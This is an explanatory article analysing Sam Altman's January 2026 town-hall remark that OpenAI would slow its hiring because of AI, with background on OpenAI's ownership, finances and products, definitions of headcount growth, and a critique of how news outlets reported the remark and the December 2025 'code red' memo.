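# Sam Altman's January 2026 announcement that OpenAI would slow its hiring because of AI

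## OpenAI at the start of 2026 and the terms used here

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a livestreamed town hall for developers on January 26, 2026, that the company would "dramatically slow down" how fast it grows, because AI lets fewer people do more. Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace*, tied the remark to a worsening financial crunch. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to almost double its staff by the end of the year. Whether the plan contradicts the remark depends partly on what sort of company OpenAI is and partly on what "growing more slowly" means.

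### Ownership and control

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to expand its research and products. On October 28, 2025, it announced a reorganization of both, which OpenAI's *Our structure* describes. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This kind of company can earn profits for its shareholders but must also pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of people who own no shares.

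Only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors, and it can replace them at any time, even though it held just 26% of the Group when the reorganization closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. In practice, nearly the same people sit on both boards, including Altman.

Those percentages have since changed because OpenAI has sold new shares. In February 2026 it announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), the Foundation's stake was then worth more than $180 billion. Reuters valued the whole company at $840 billion after that round, so the Foundation's share had probably fallen to a little over a fifth.

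Microsoft is a supplier to OpenAI as well as an owner. Under the October 2025 agreement, as Microsoft (2025) summarized it, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. Microsoft kept rights to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but gave up its right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing. In March, OpenAI (2026) listed Oracle, Amazon and its competitor Google among its cloud suppliers.

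### Products and rivals

Most people know OpenAI through ChatGPT, which anyone can use for free. In January 2026 individuals could also pay for the Go plan ($8 a month), Plus ($20) or Pro ($200), according to the marketing news site PPC Land, and OpenAI sold separate plans to workplaces. By late February ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers, so roughly one user in eighteen was paying, not counting about 9 million more with paid business accounts.

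OpenAI also sells developers access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to a model. OpenAI charges for this by usage. It also sells Codex, an AI coding agent that edits files and runs tests after a programmer describes a change. Codex was still fairly small when Altman spoke. Its weekly users more than tripled between New Year and late February, reaching 1.6 million, which implies about half a million in early January.

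Ten days before the January 26 town hall, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would start testing ads in the United States within weeks, on the free and Go plans only. It did not yet have an advertising business at the time of the town hall.

Its main rivals that month were Google and Anthropic. Google competed for the general public with its Gemini app. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) notes that two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google had insisted it had no current plans to put ads in the app. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, competed mainly for businesses and programmers. Its revenue was less than half of OpenAI's but was growing very fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that its annual sales pace rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9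 billion by January 2026. Before the summer, investors valued Anthropic above OpenAI for the first time.

Business customers affect how many people OpenAI needs to hire, because selling to them takes staff. A person can subscribe to ChatGPT without talking to anyone at OpenAI, but a bank that wants it for 20,000 employees will probably want a salesperson, a contract lawyer and an engineer to connect it to the bank's systems. By the end of March, businesses supplied more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and the company expected them to supply as much as consumers by the end of the year.

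### The people an AI company employs

Researchers design and train the models. Engineers build the products and keep them running. Sales staff find customers and negotiate with them, and support staff help them when something breaks. Operations, used loosely, covers the rest: finance, legal work, recruiting, and the planning and running of data centers.

An undated list on OpenAI's careers page has 795 openings, including research jobs on training agents and engineering jobs on Codex. The list also includes account directors for large companies in Tokyo, Seoul, Sydney and London, weekend support engineers in Dublin and Toronto, a critical facilities manager for data centers, an accountant for computing infrastructure, and a camera software engineer for a consumer device.

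The need for each kind of worker grows with something different. Sales jobs grow with the number of large customers and countries, which a coding agent has little effect on. Data center jobs grow with the number of sites. Research is limited by computing power as well as talent, since a new researcher can't contribute much without chips to run experiments on. AI coding agents replace human hours most directly in programming, so a company could plausibly need fewer engineers for each product while it opens a sales office in Seoul.

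Even for engineers, though, AI could either reduce or increase hiring. If Codex lets one engineer do the work of two, OpenAI can build the same products with half as many engineers. But each engineer also becomes more valuable, so a company with a long list of things to build and plenty of investors' money might hire more of them.

Job advertisements give some evidence of a shift toward sales. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, found that sales and related roles rose from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's open positions over a year, and from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's. Epoch AI cautions that advertisements show the jobs a company wants to fill, not the people it employs, and that a single listing might produce ten hires or none. The number of engineering jobs could also have grown while sales' share rose, if the total rose enough. According to Reuters, the hiring plan that the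 Financial Times reported in March covered product development, engineering, research and sales, plus specialists in "technical ambassadorship", who would help businesses get more out of OpenAI's tools.

### What "growing more slowly" means

*Headcount* is the number of people a company employs at a given date. Here it leaves out contractors unless the text says otherwise. It rises when people join and falls when they leave, and a company can restrain it in several ways that news coverage tends to blur:

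- In a *hiring slowdown*, the company keeps recruiting but adds people at a lower rate than before.
- In a *hiring freeze*, it stops recruiting, apart from exceptions.
- In *layoffs*, it ends the jobs of people it already employs.

*Attrition* is staff leaving by their own choice. It shrinks a workforce unless the company replaces the people who leave.

The trouble is the phrase "at a lower rate" in the first definition, because there are two ordinary ways to measure a rate of growth. One is the number of people a company adds in a year. The other is that number as a percentage of the staff it started with:

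$$\text{growth rate} = \frac{\text{people who join} - \text{people who leave}}{\text{headcount at the start}}$$

A hypothetical company begins one year with 1,000 employees, hires 1,000 more and loses nobody, so it grows by 100%. It begins a later year with 3,000 employees, hires 1,500 more and again loses nobody, so it grows by 50%. Its chief executive can truthfully say that growth has halved, even though the company hired 50% more people than in the earlier year.

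If a growing company adds fewer people than it did the year before, its percentage growth must also fall, because a smaller number is divided by a larger one. But its percentage growth can fall for years while the number of people it adds each year keeps rising. The invented company, with its 3,000 employees, would have to hire fewer than 1,000 people to slow down by both measures, which would bring its growth rate below 33%, a third of its starting rate.

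Headcount also depends on attrition. If 300 of the 3,000 employees resign during the year, the 1,500 hires raise headcount by only 1,200, or 40%, so counting job offers would overstate the growth. With a hiring freeze instead, the company would finish the year with 2,700 people without laying anyone off.

### Terms for computing and money

*Compute* means the chips and data centers that companies use to train and run AI models. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), called it "the scarcest resource in AI" and measured it in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power. By Friar's figures, OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, and its revenue grew at almost exactly the same rate. Friar believes more compute would have brought in customers faster, which helps explain OpenAI's spending on compute.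 The similar growth rates don't prove this, because having more customers would also lead a company to buy more compute.

*Inference* is running a trained model to get an answer or complete a task. Training is a large expense that comes before the first sale, while inference costs money every time someone uses the model. OpenAI plans for the two separately, and its February deal with Nvidia covered 3 gigawatts of capacity for inference and 2 for training.

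An *agent*, such as Codex, is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. An agent generally uses far more inference than a chatbot does for a single reply, so a company that hands work to agents saves on salaries but pays for compute.

*Cash burn* is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in over a period. A company that collects $10 billion in a year and spends $18 billion has burned $8 billion, and it has to cover the gap with savings, loans or money from investors.

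*Spending commitments* are contracts and announced plans to buy compute in future years. The $250 billion of Azure services is an example. Commitments count as cash burn only when OpenAI pays, so adding them to burn combines two different measures. Some commitments are firmer than others. Friar wrote that OpenAI has to make them years in advance, but that it builds flexibility into the contracts and releases the money in stages as demand appears.

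*Annualized revenue* is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion annualized. When sales are rising quickly, annualized revenue is much higher than what customers have paid so far. For instance, OpenAI announced that its advertising test had passed $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks, but six weeks at that pace would bring in only about $12 million. Friar's figure of more than $20 billion for 2025 is also annualized, so it is higher than what OpenAI collected that year.

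Anthropic put its annualized revenue above $47 billion in May 2026, and Bloomberg's sources put OpenAI's above $40 billion in August. These figures may not be directly comparable. *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, cautions that the two companies may count over different periods and by different methods.

### Timeline, December 2025 to December 2026

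- **December 2, 2025:** OpenAI issues an internal "code red" directive to improve ChatGPT, by PPC Land's dating.
- **January 16, 2026:** OpenAI announces that it will test advertising.
- **January 18:** Friar publishes the essay on OpenAI's business model.
- **January 26:** Altman speaks at the town hall.
- **February 27:** OpenAI announces $110 billion of new investment.
- **March 21:** The Financial Times reports the plan to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000.
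- **March 31:** OpenAI closes the funding round, by then $122 billion.
- **June 1:** Anthropic announces that it has filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.
- **June 8:** OpenAI announces a confidential filing of its own.
- **June 25:** Bloomberg reports that OpenAI may put off its listing until 2027.
- **November 6:** OpenAI receives $11 billion from investors, according to Bloomberg's sources, whose account Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, passed on.
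- **December 4:** The latest revenue figure, for the end of November, appears in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

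## What Altman said about hiring at the town hall

### The event

On Sunday, January 25, 2026, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would host a "town hall for AI builders" (people who make products with AI models) the next day to get feedback as it began work on a new generation of tools. He called the event an experiment with a new format, and Benzinga reported beforehand that he had invited developers to send in questions. The livestream started on YouTube at 4 p.m. Pacific time on Monday. That was midnight in London and 9 a.m. on Tuesday in Japan (ASCII.jp, 2026), which probably explains why some accounts date the event January 27.

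Altman took questions for about an hour at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco from an audience of developers, startup founders and students. Nguyen, a student who attended, recalls in *OpenAI Townhall* that the event was much larger than the meetup for student ChatGPT users that had brought Nguyen to the city. Next Lab reports in *Our Student Walked Into OpenAI Headquarters*, apparently about the same event, that Nguyen raised usability problems with Altman directly.

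The questions ranged from the price of AI models to biological weapons and kindergarten. Hiring seems to have come up well into the hour, after a discussion of how far people should trust agents, based on the order of topics in Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), an unofficial summary of the recording. The questioner asked whether AI had changed how OpenAI interviews candidates, not how many people the company would hire.

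### The hiring answer

Altman discussed the company's size first and interviews afterward. Tarre (2026), in *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers*, quotes his main statement: "We are planning to dramatically slow down how quickly we grow." His reason was that "we'll be able to do so much more with fewer people."

He then said he wanted to avoid hiring aggressively, then realizing that AI can handle a lot of the work and needing to have some uncomfortable conversations, as The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule* paraphrases it. He hoped other companies would avoid this too. OpenAI would instead "hire more slowly but keep hiring."

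That last phrase rules out a hiring freeze, and nothing in the answer suggests layoffs. If OpenAI is still growing, it won't have fewer people than it has today, so by "fewer people" Altman must have meant fewer than the same amount of work would otherwise take.

Altman said OpenAI was "planning" to slow down, so the slowdown hadn't necessarily started, and "we'll be able to" is a forecast. He didn't say that OpenAI had measured how much AI had raised its staff's output and cut its hiring targets to match, though he may have had such figures.

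He also gave no number, date or list of affected jobs, and he didn't say what the new pace would be slower than. The missing baseline is the biggest problem, because Altman could have meant that OpenAI would add fewer people each year, that its growth percentage would fall, or that it would grow more slowly than it had planned. In the last case, if a company hired 1,000 people last year and cut this year's plan from 3,000 to 2,000, its managers would feel that they had slowed down dramatically, but it would still be hiring twice as many people as before.

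Altman's wording somewhat favors the strictest of these readings. "How quickly we grow" could refer to a percentage, but most listeners would take "hire more slowly" to mean adding fewer new people each month than OpenAI had been. It would be odd to say that of a company about to hire more people than ever. Still, he was speaking off the cuff, so it would be a mistake to treat either phrase as precisely worded.

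Altman gave no date, so the slowdown could have begun the following week or after one more big round of recruiting. He also didn't list the jobs it would affect. The only work he went on to describe in the exchange was programming, but he said "we," which includes the salespeople and data center staff too.

### The interview he wanted

Altman then answered the question by describing a new kind of test for engineers. OpenAI would give a candidate a task that one person couldn't have finished in two weeks a year earlier, and watch the candidate finish it in 10 to 20 minutes using AI.

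Two working weeks are about 80 hours. Doing that much work in 20 minutes means working 240 times as fast, and doing it in 10 minutes means working 480 times as fast. The true ratio would be higher, because Altman specified a task that couldn't be finished in two weeks.

Those figures can't apply to an engineer's whole job. If OpenAI's engineers had become 240 times as productive at everything, the company would have had little need to hire more. An interviewer would choose a task that suits the tools, such as a self-contained program with a clear goal and no old code to work around. Engineers also spend time deciding what to build, reviewing each other's changes and finding out why something broke.

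The test fits the plan to hire more slowly. Applicants would presumably do well on it if they can break a job into parts, give an agent clear instructions and notice when the result is wrong. If a few people can do that very well, and each can do a lot of work, a company has good reason to be selective and hire fewer people.

Altman had been judging candidates partly on their use of AI for some time. In an October 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked what he looked for. Altman said that using AI only as a better Google search is "a yellow flag," though not necessarily a disqualifying one. He prefers people who have thought seriously about what their working day will look like in three years.

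It is less clear whether OpenAI adopted the new test. In July 2026, its published *Interview guide* listed pair coding (solving a programming problem together with an interviewer), take-home projects and technical tests, followed by four to six hours of final interviews. For engineers, it listed well-designed solutions, high-quality code, good performance and thorough testing as criteria. It didn't mention AI tools, but it said that formats vary by team, so some teams could be using Altman's version without advertising it.

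### The "fully AI company"

In the same exchange, Altman said that other companies that don't adopt AI aggressively will "eventually just be outcompeted by a fully AI company," one without the "silly policies that prevent big companies from using AI," as Tarre quotes him. According to Stellar Moments' summary, he was imagining a business that consists of computer chips and has no employees. He admitted, according to the same summary, that this sounds self-serving from the head of OpenAI, but insisted that the point matters for the stability of society.

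Altman's warning sounds self-serving, because OpenAI sells the product he was telling companies to adopt faster. The warning could still be right, but his interest is a reason to look for support beyond his word. He named no company that had lost to a competitor of this kind.

He had made a milder version of the argument in May 2025, at an event for startup founders held by the venture capital firm Sequoia. In the transcript, Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'*, he complains about companies whose information security council meets once a year to decide which applications employees may use, while the technology changes every quarter or two. He expected big companies to resist AI for another couple of years, then scramble to adopt it when it was more or less too late. At that point he expected startups with small staffs to win, but by January he was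 describing the threat as a company with no people.

The mechanism is plausible. If two companies sell the same service and one pays for inference where the other pays salaries, the first can charge less, provided that the AI does the work well enough. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and Altman gave a reason to doubt it in the same hour. The Decoder reports that he had resolved never to give Codex full access to his computer, but abandoned the resolution after two hours. He worried that people would "sleepwalk" into relying on agents before anyone had built the security to contain a rare but catastrophic failure. A rule that stops employees from connecting an agent to the company's files is the kind of policy he had called silly, but it offers some protection against the failure he feared.

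OpenAI had been slow to adopt AI in places too, which makes slow adoption at a bank or a hospital less surprising. Altman told Cowen in October that much of the company's traffic on Slack, its internal messaging service, was "fake work," and that AI agents could probably settle most of it among themselves. But OpenAI was "very far" from having such a system for its own staff. He said this was because the company hadn't tried, not because of the models, and that "people get stuck in their own ways of doing things."

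Altman repeated the warning after the town hall, at the 2026 Cisco AI Summit. He said that companies that aren't set up to adopt AI workers quickly would be at "a huge disadvantage," according to TechRadar's *Companies that are not set up to quickly adopt AI workers*. This time he added that adopting them would take a lot of work and some risk.

### Would there still be jobs for engineers?

The first question at the town hall was whether demand for software engineers would fall if AI made software much cheaper to write. Altman didn't think so, which seems at odds with OpenAI's plan to slow hiring. He said that what it means to be an engineer is "going to super change," with far less time spent typing and debugging code, but that demand for people who can get computers to do useful things would rise.

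The question drew on the Jevons paradox. Serious Insights' *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter* explains that using a resource more efficiently often leads people to use more of it in total. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed this with coal in 1865. Better steam engines needed less coal for each task, which made steam power cheap enough for many new uses, so Britain burned more coal.

Whether the same happens with engineers depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose AI lets each engineer produce $a$ times as much software, and the price of software falls in proportion. Let $\varepsilon$ be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy as the price drops. If it stays constant, customers buy $a^{\varepsilon}$ times as much software, and the number of engineers needed is multiplied by

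$$\frac{a^{\varepsilon}}{a} = a^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

If output per engineer doubles and $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, the industry needs about 41% more engineers. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, it needs about 29% fewer. So Altman was in effect assuming that $\varepsilon$ is above 1 for software. According to Stellar Moments' summary, his evidence was that each time programming tools improved in the past, more people took up programming and the world wanted more software.

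History may be a poor guide here. Serious Insights compares AI to earlier steps in programming, such as the move from assembly language, which spells out a processor's individual instructions, to more readable languages. But those tools couldn't reason about what to build. A person still had to write the program, and an agent can now do much of that work.

Altman also had a broad idea of engineering. He expected many people to use software made for one person or a small group, and to keep adapting it themselves. An accountant who asks Codex for a tool to sort invoices is telling a computer what to do without anyone hiring an engineer. He gave a similar example months later, in Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026). A man had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to build a product for a small niche in one industry and sold it to 50 people for around $500 a month. Altman said it would once have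 cost millions of dollars in software engineers. This is an example of the Jevons paradox in software, since the product wouldn't otherwise exist, but it created no engineering jobs.

Altman's opening answer is consistent with his hiring answer because the first was about the whole economy and the second was about OpenAI, which still planned to keep hiring. Total demand for engineers could rise while OpenAI hires fewer of them, just as total coal use could rise while one mill burned less.

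The claims are hard to reconcile, though. If cheaper software makes companies want more engineers, OpenAI should be among the first to want more, because it has early access to the best tools. Altman predicted the reverse. The claims could still be consistent if OpenAI lacks the compute to support more researchers, or if Altman thinks a bigger company gets less done per person. He mentioned neither reason in his answer about hiring, but he had argued the second before.

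### What he had said before about small teams

At the Sequoia event in May 2025, an interviewer asked how OpenAI had released products faster as it grew. Altman replied that many companies make the mistake of growing without doing more. They "get bigger because you're supposed to get bigger," and end up with 40 people in every meeting, fighting over control of some small part of the product. He said a company that grows had "better do a lot more things," and that he wanted small teams with a lot of responsibility and everyone busy.

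This argument was about coordination and would apply even to a company without AI. OpenAI could still grow fast under this argument if it took on enough new work to keep people occupied, and Altman thought it had a lot to build. Separately, when asked how OpenAI used its own models, he said they wrote a lot of its code, including "the parts that actually matter," but he didn't know what share and thought counting lines was an insane way to measure it.

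In October, Cowen asked Altman how long it would be before AI did 85% of the work of running a substantial division of OpenAI. "Some small single-digit number of years," Altman said. He added that it would be a failure on his part if OpenAI weren't the first big company with an AI chief executive, and that he used the idea as a thought experiment for designing the organization. Cowen also guessed that two or three people with AI would be running billion-dollar companies in about two and a half years, which would be the spring of 2028. Altman agreed and thought the AI could be ready sooner, but he expected people to take longer because they trust other people more than they trust an AI, even when they shouldn't.

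The January remark was therefore consistent with what Altman had been saying for at least eight months, but he now added a consequence for OpenAI's near-term hiring. In October, when Cowen asked how he had been getting so much done, Altman answered that OpenAI had been able to "hire and promote great people" and that he delegated a lot to them.

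## How news outlets reported the remark

Most people who heard about Altman's remark on hiring probably got it from a news report, not from the hour-long livestream. The reports quote the same few sentences. Most accept Altman's explanation that OpenAI would slow its hiring because of AI, but one suggests that money problems were the real cause.

### The January reports

Much of the coverage seems to come from a report by Business Insider, an American business news site. The site gave AI as the cause of the slowdown, stressed that OpenAI wasn't freezing its hiring, and mentioned the weak US job market as context.

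The financial news site Benzinga published its report early the next morning. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring*, Gairola (2026) also treated AI as the cause and did not mention OpenAI's finances. The article, which Benzinga produced partly with AI tools, slightly overstates Altman's claim. It paraphrases him as saying that the technology already "allows employees to do significantly more work than before." This turns his forecast into a claim about the present, which someone could check against OpenAI's output.

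Gairola also wrote that Altman had emphasized that OpenAI wasn't freezing hiring or moving away from human workers. Altman did say OpenAI would keep hiring, but the point about human workers looks like Gairola's own interpretation. In the same exchange, Altman imagined a company with no employees beating companies that were slow to adopt AI.

The business channel CNBC discussed the remark the same day on its technology program, TechCheck. The description of the podcast episode, *OpenAI to “Dramatically” slow hiring* (2026), lists the remark alongside that week's layoffs at Pinterest and Amazon and introduces a discussion of what it means "as AI reshapes the tech workforce." This pairing could give the wrong impression, because Altman had recommended slower hiring as a way to avoid layoffs.

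IT Brief, a trade site for people who buy and manage companies' technology, treated hiring as a minor item. Tarre covered the town hall as a product roadmap and mentioned OpenAI's headcount in the eighth of ten short sections, between biosecurity and a planned "Sign in with ChatGPT" button. Tarre's paraphrase is the most careful of the group. It says OpenAI is slowing "its own headcount growth" because it expects smaller teams to achieve more, which presents the gains as a forecast and the change as slower growth. But Tarre left out the promise to keep hiring, so IT Brief's readers had less reason than Benzinga's to rule out a freeze.

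### Where the financial explanation came from

Futurism, a science and technology news site, headlined its story "Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace as Financial Crunch Tightens." The headline could be read to mean that Altman had admitted to a financial crunch, but none of the reports quotes him mentioning money in his answer about hiring.

Tangermann, a senior editor at the site, wrote that it was "maybe" not surprising that OpenAI was slowing down, given its competition and finances. In December, Altman had sent staff the "code red" memo, urging them to focus on ChatGPT as competitors gained ground. In January, OpenAI had announced advertising, which Altman had called a "last resort" in 2024. The company planned to spend well over $1 trillion on data centers while its revenue lagged far behind, and unnamed experts had warned that it could run out of cash within 18 months.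 Tangermann added that ChatGPT's subscriber growth was stalling and that Google, unlike OpenAI, could pay for AI out of an established business.

All of this gives OpenAI a motive to save money, but none of it is about hiring. Tangermann cited no budget, no internal message about recruitment, and no employee who had heard managers connect the slowdown to cash. The only internal document in the article is the code red memo, which Tangermann describes as an instruction about what to work on. The article also quotes George Noble, a former Fidelity manager, who argued that each improvement in AI now takes far more computing power. That might be bad news for OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why the company would hire fewer people.

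Tangermann relied on Business Insider for the remark itself. The credit comes at the end of a sentence in which Tangermann also wrote that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars each quarter, so a reader could easily think Business Insider had linked the losses to the hiring plan. Tangermann cited no document or insider to support a financial cause, and neither did Gairola, Tarre or CNBC's episode description. The explanation was an inference, and Tangermann mostly worded it as one, with "maybe" in the text and "could be indicative of a tough time ahead" near the end, but the headline has no such hedge.

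Tangermann also left out the sentence in which Altman gave his reason, that OpenAI would be able to do more with fewer people. The article does quote Altman's warning about companies that hire too fast and then find that AI can do a lot of the work. But without the other sentence, readers couldn't easily see that Altman's explanation differed from the one in the headline.

The reports that named AI as the cause also had little evidence, since their only source was Altman, whose company sells AI. A chief executive who needs investors' money is unlikely to volunteer that cash is short, so his silence about money is weak evidence that it wasn't a factor. Both explanations could be true, because AI could have made slower hiring possible while a shortage of cash made it attractive. The strength of the financial explanation depends largely on the size of OpenAI's payroll relative to its spending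 on compute, which Tangermann didn't discuss.

### How the wording changed

Altman's main statement was about how quickly OpenAI would grow. Gairola's headline, CNBC's description and Futurism's subheading all quote "dramatically slow down" but apply it to hiring. This change is defensible because Altman also said that OpenAI would "hire more slowly." However, slower growth isn't the same as slower hiring, since higher attrition would also slow growth.

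"Slashing" is a harsher word than Altman's, though slashing the *pace* of hiring is close to slowing it dramatically. Tangermann went further, suggesting that years of aggressive hiring across the AI sector "could be screeching to a halt." One company's plan to keep hiring, but more slowly, is weak evidence of a halt across the sector.

The story began to lose its hedges as other people repeated it. On January 28 a user of Tiger Droppings, a message board for Louisiana State University sports fans, opened a thread called *OpenAI to dramatically slow hiring under financial crunch* (2026). Futurism's headline had linked the slowdown to the crunch with "as," which can simply mean that the two happened at the same time, while "under" makes the crunch sound like the cause. The user also began the quotation from Futurism at "So maybe it's not surprising," leaving out the evidence in the preceding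 paragraphs.

The Malaysian site Siakap Keli confused the hiring announcement with the December memo. Its headline, *Sam Altman Keluarkan Amaran "Code Red"* ("Sam Altman issues 'code red' warning"), presents the memo as the news. The article opens with the warning, moves straight on to the hiring plan, and then places "the announcement" at a recent town hall, so readers could easily conclude that Altman had declared the code red there. It shares several details with Tangermann's article, including the slowing subscriber growth and the "last resort" quotation about ads. But the writer must have had another source as well, because the article includes two quotations that Tangermann left out, one on doing more with fewer people and one on the "fully AI company." The first omits the word "dramatically."

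*Sam Altman said OpenAI plans to "dramatically slow" its hiring pace*, from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, omits the financial explanation. Like Gairola's article, it includes the reassurances that OpenAI hasn't frozen hiring and isn't replacing people entirely, which suggests that both writers drew on Business Insider. Its English quotations seem to have been translated into Ukrainian and back, so Altman's "very uncomfortable conversation" has become "really unpleasant conversations," though this doesn't distort the meaning.

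The *Altman Insight Feed*, an undated digest on the site nbot.ai, contains a much worse error. It describes a "company-wide hiring freeze" at OpenAI that restricts recruitment mainly to AI safety, governance and ethical oversight. The passage gives no source, so it may not be based on the January remark. The described freeze contradicts Altman's promise to keep hiring and doesn't fit the wide range of openings on OpenAI's careers page.

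None of the January reports includes a comment from OpenAI, and the company doesn't seem to have publicly corrected any of them. Reporters could watch the recording of Altman's remark, but he didn't say what the new hiring pace would be slower than, or whether money had played a part. None of the reporters mentions having asked about either point.

### The March reports

In March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to expand to 8,000 employees. Only one of eleven articles about the plan mentioned Altman's January remark about slower hiring, though it was obviously relevant.

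This is odd because several writers contrasted OpenAI with other companies, when less than eight weeks earlier Altman had cited AI as his reason for slowing OpenAI's own hiring. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) contrasts the plan with years of layoffs elsewhere in the industry and describes OpenAI as "doing the opposite." Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) contrasts it with companies that lay people off or pause hiring, "often citing AI as the reason."

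Capacity's *OpenAI to double workforce to 8,000 amid industry layoffs* (2026) quotes Altman on AI and jobs, but instead of the hiring remark it uses one about "AI washing," by which he meant companies blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Entrepreneur's *Sam Altman Issued a ‘Code Red’* describes Altman's solution to OpenAI's problems as "hire aggressively and refocus," although in January he had told developers that OpenAI shouldn't hire "super aggressively."

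Two of the outlets had covered the January remark. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* attributes much of the new hiring to Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building agents into a company's daily work, because Frontier requires staff at customers' sites. This could have helped explain why OpenAI needed more people after all, but the article doesn't discuss this.

Futurism called OpenAI's plan for a hiring spree a possible "striking counterpoint" to the idea that AI frees companies from needing human staff, but did not mention its own earlier story about OpenAI needing fewer people. It also took the company's willingness to go on a hiring spree as a sign that "the alarm bells are indeed going off." In January, Tangermann had taken slower hiring as a possible sign of trouble. Both readings could be right, since a shortage of cash pushes a company to hire less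 and a strong competitor can push it to hire more. But the pace of hiring is weak evidence of trouble if both fast and slow hiring count as signs of it.

Five of the eleven articles mentioned the code red memo, probably in part because of copying. Reuters ended its report with a sentence about Altman "pausing non-core projects and redirecting teams" in December, and the same phrase appears in Capacity's article and in Republic World's *OpenAI Plans to Double Workforce to 8,000 by 2026*. Writers who take their background from a news agency tend to repeat its omissions too. The memo also fit with competition, which was how most of them explained the plan. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) and StartupTalky's *OpenAI's 8,000 Hiring Plan in 2026* (2026) both attribute the plan to competition with Anthropic, but neither mentions the memo or the January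 remark. StartupTalky also says OpenAI would hire "8,000 more people," although 8,000 was the planned total.

The exception was *OpenAI targets 8,000 employees by 2026 amid compute limits*, an article on cryptocurrency sites. It used Altman's remark as a reason to doubt the plan, arguing that no official document confirmed the 8,000 figure and that OpenAI's leaders had signaled a deliberate slowdown. The comparison was worth making, but the article called the origin of the figure unclear and never mentioned the Financial Times, which had two sources with direct knowledge of the plan. It also called the public event for developers a "company town hall," which sounds like a staff meeting.

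The article also misquotes Altman as saying that OpenAI will "get vastly more done with far fewer people." He said "so much more" and "fewer." The article credits the wording to a site called economy.ac, and it appeared on Coincu and BitcoinEthereumNews before the crypto exchange MEXC reposted it. Several of its links carry a tracking tag naming OpenAI, so the writer may have found the sources with OpenAI's search tools. "Far fewer people" could easily suggest a shrinking workforce, which would make a plan to reach 8,000 employees look less believable than Altman's actual words do.

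OpenAI didn't clear up the apparent conflict. It didn't immediately respond to Reuters or to Bloomberg, where Tetley's article originated. A spokesman did speak to the Financial Times, but the comments Futurism passed on were about figures from the payments company Ramp, which suggested that business customers were choosing Anthropic over OpenAI. He called it "insane" to work out market share from Ramp's credit card data.

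## The December 2025 "code red" memo

Tangermann counted the "code red" memo among the signs of trouble at OpenAI. If Altman had used it to cut budgets or restrain recruitment, it would be good evidence that the company wanted to save money before he attributed slower hiring to AI. OpenAI hasn't published the memo, so outsiders know it mainly through The Wall Street Journal and the technology news site The Information, which described it within about a day.

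### What Altman told staff

*Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman sent the memo on Monday, December 1, 2025. The news spread on Tuesday, which probably explains why PPC Land dates the memo December 2. Altman wrote, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT."

Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user, and to answer a wider range of questions, according to a Journal passage quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ Alert*. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) adds image generation to the list. A source told Bloomberg that Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) notes that he didn't say exactly which fixes should come first.

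To make room for this, Altman temporarily moved some people between teams and set up daily calls, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) report in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* that he also postponed advertising, a larger shopping business and, to a lesser extent, agents. OpenAI had been counting on revenue from all three to help it break even by 2030.

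The immediate cause was Gemini 3, which Google released on November 18. It beat OpenAI's best models on many benchmarks, and Google added it to its search engine the same day. The Gemini app had also grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, a bigger lead than it looks because monthly counts also include less frequent users. But in November, visits to Gemini's website rose 14.3% to 1.35 billion, while visits to ChatGPT's slipped to 5.84 billion.

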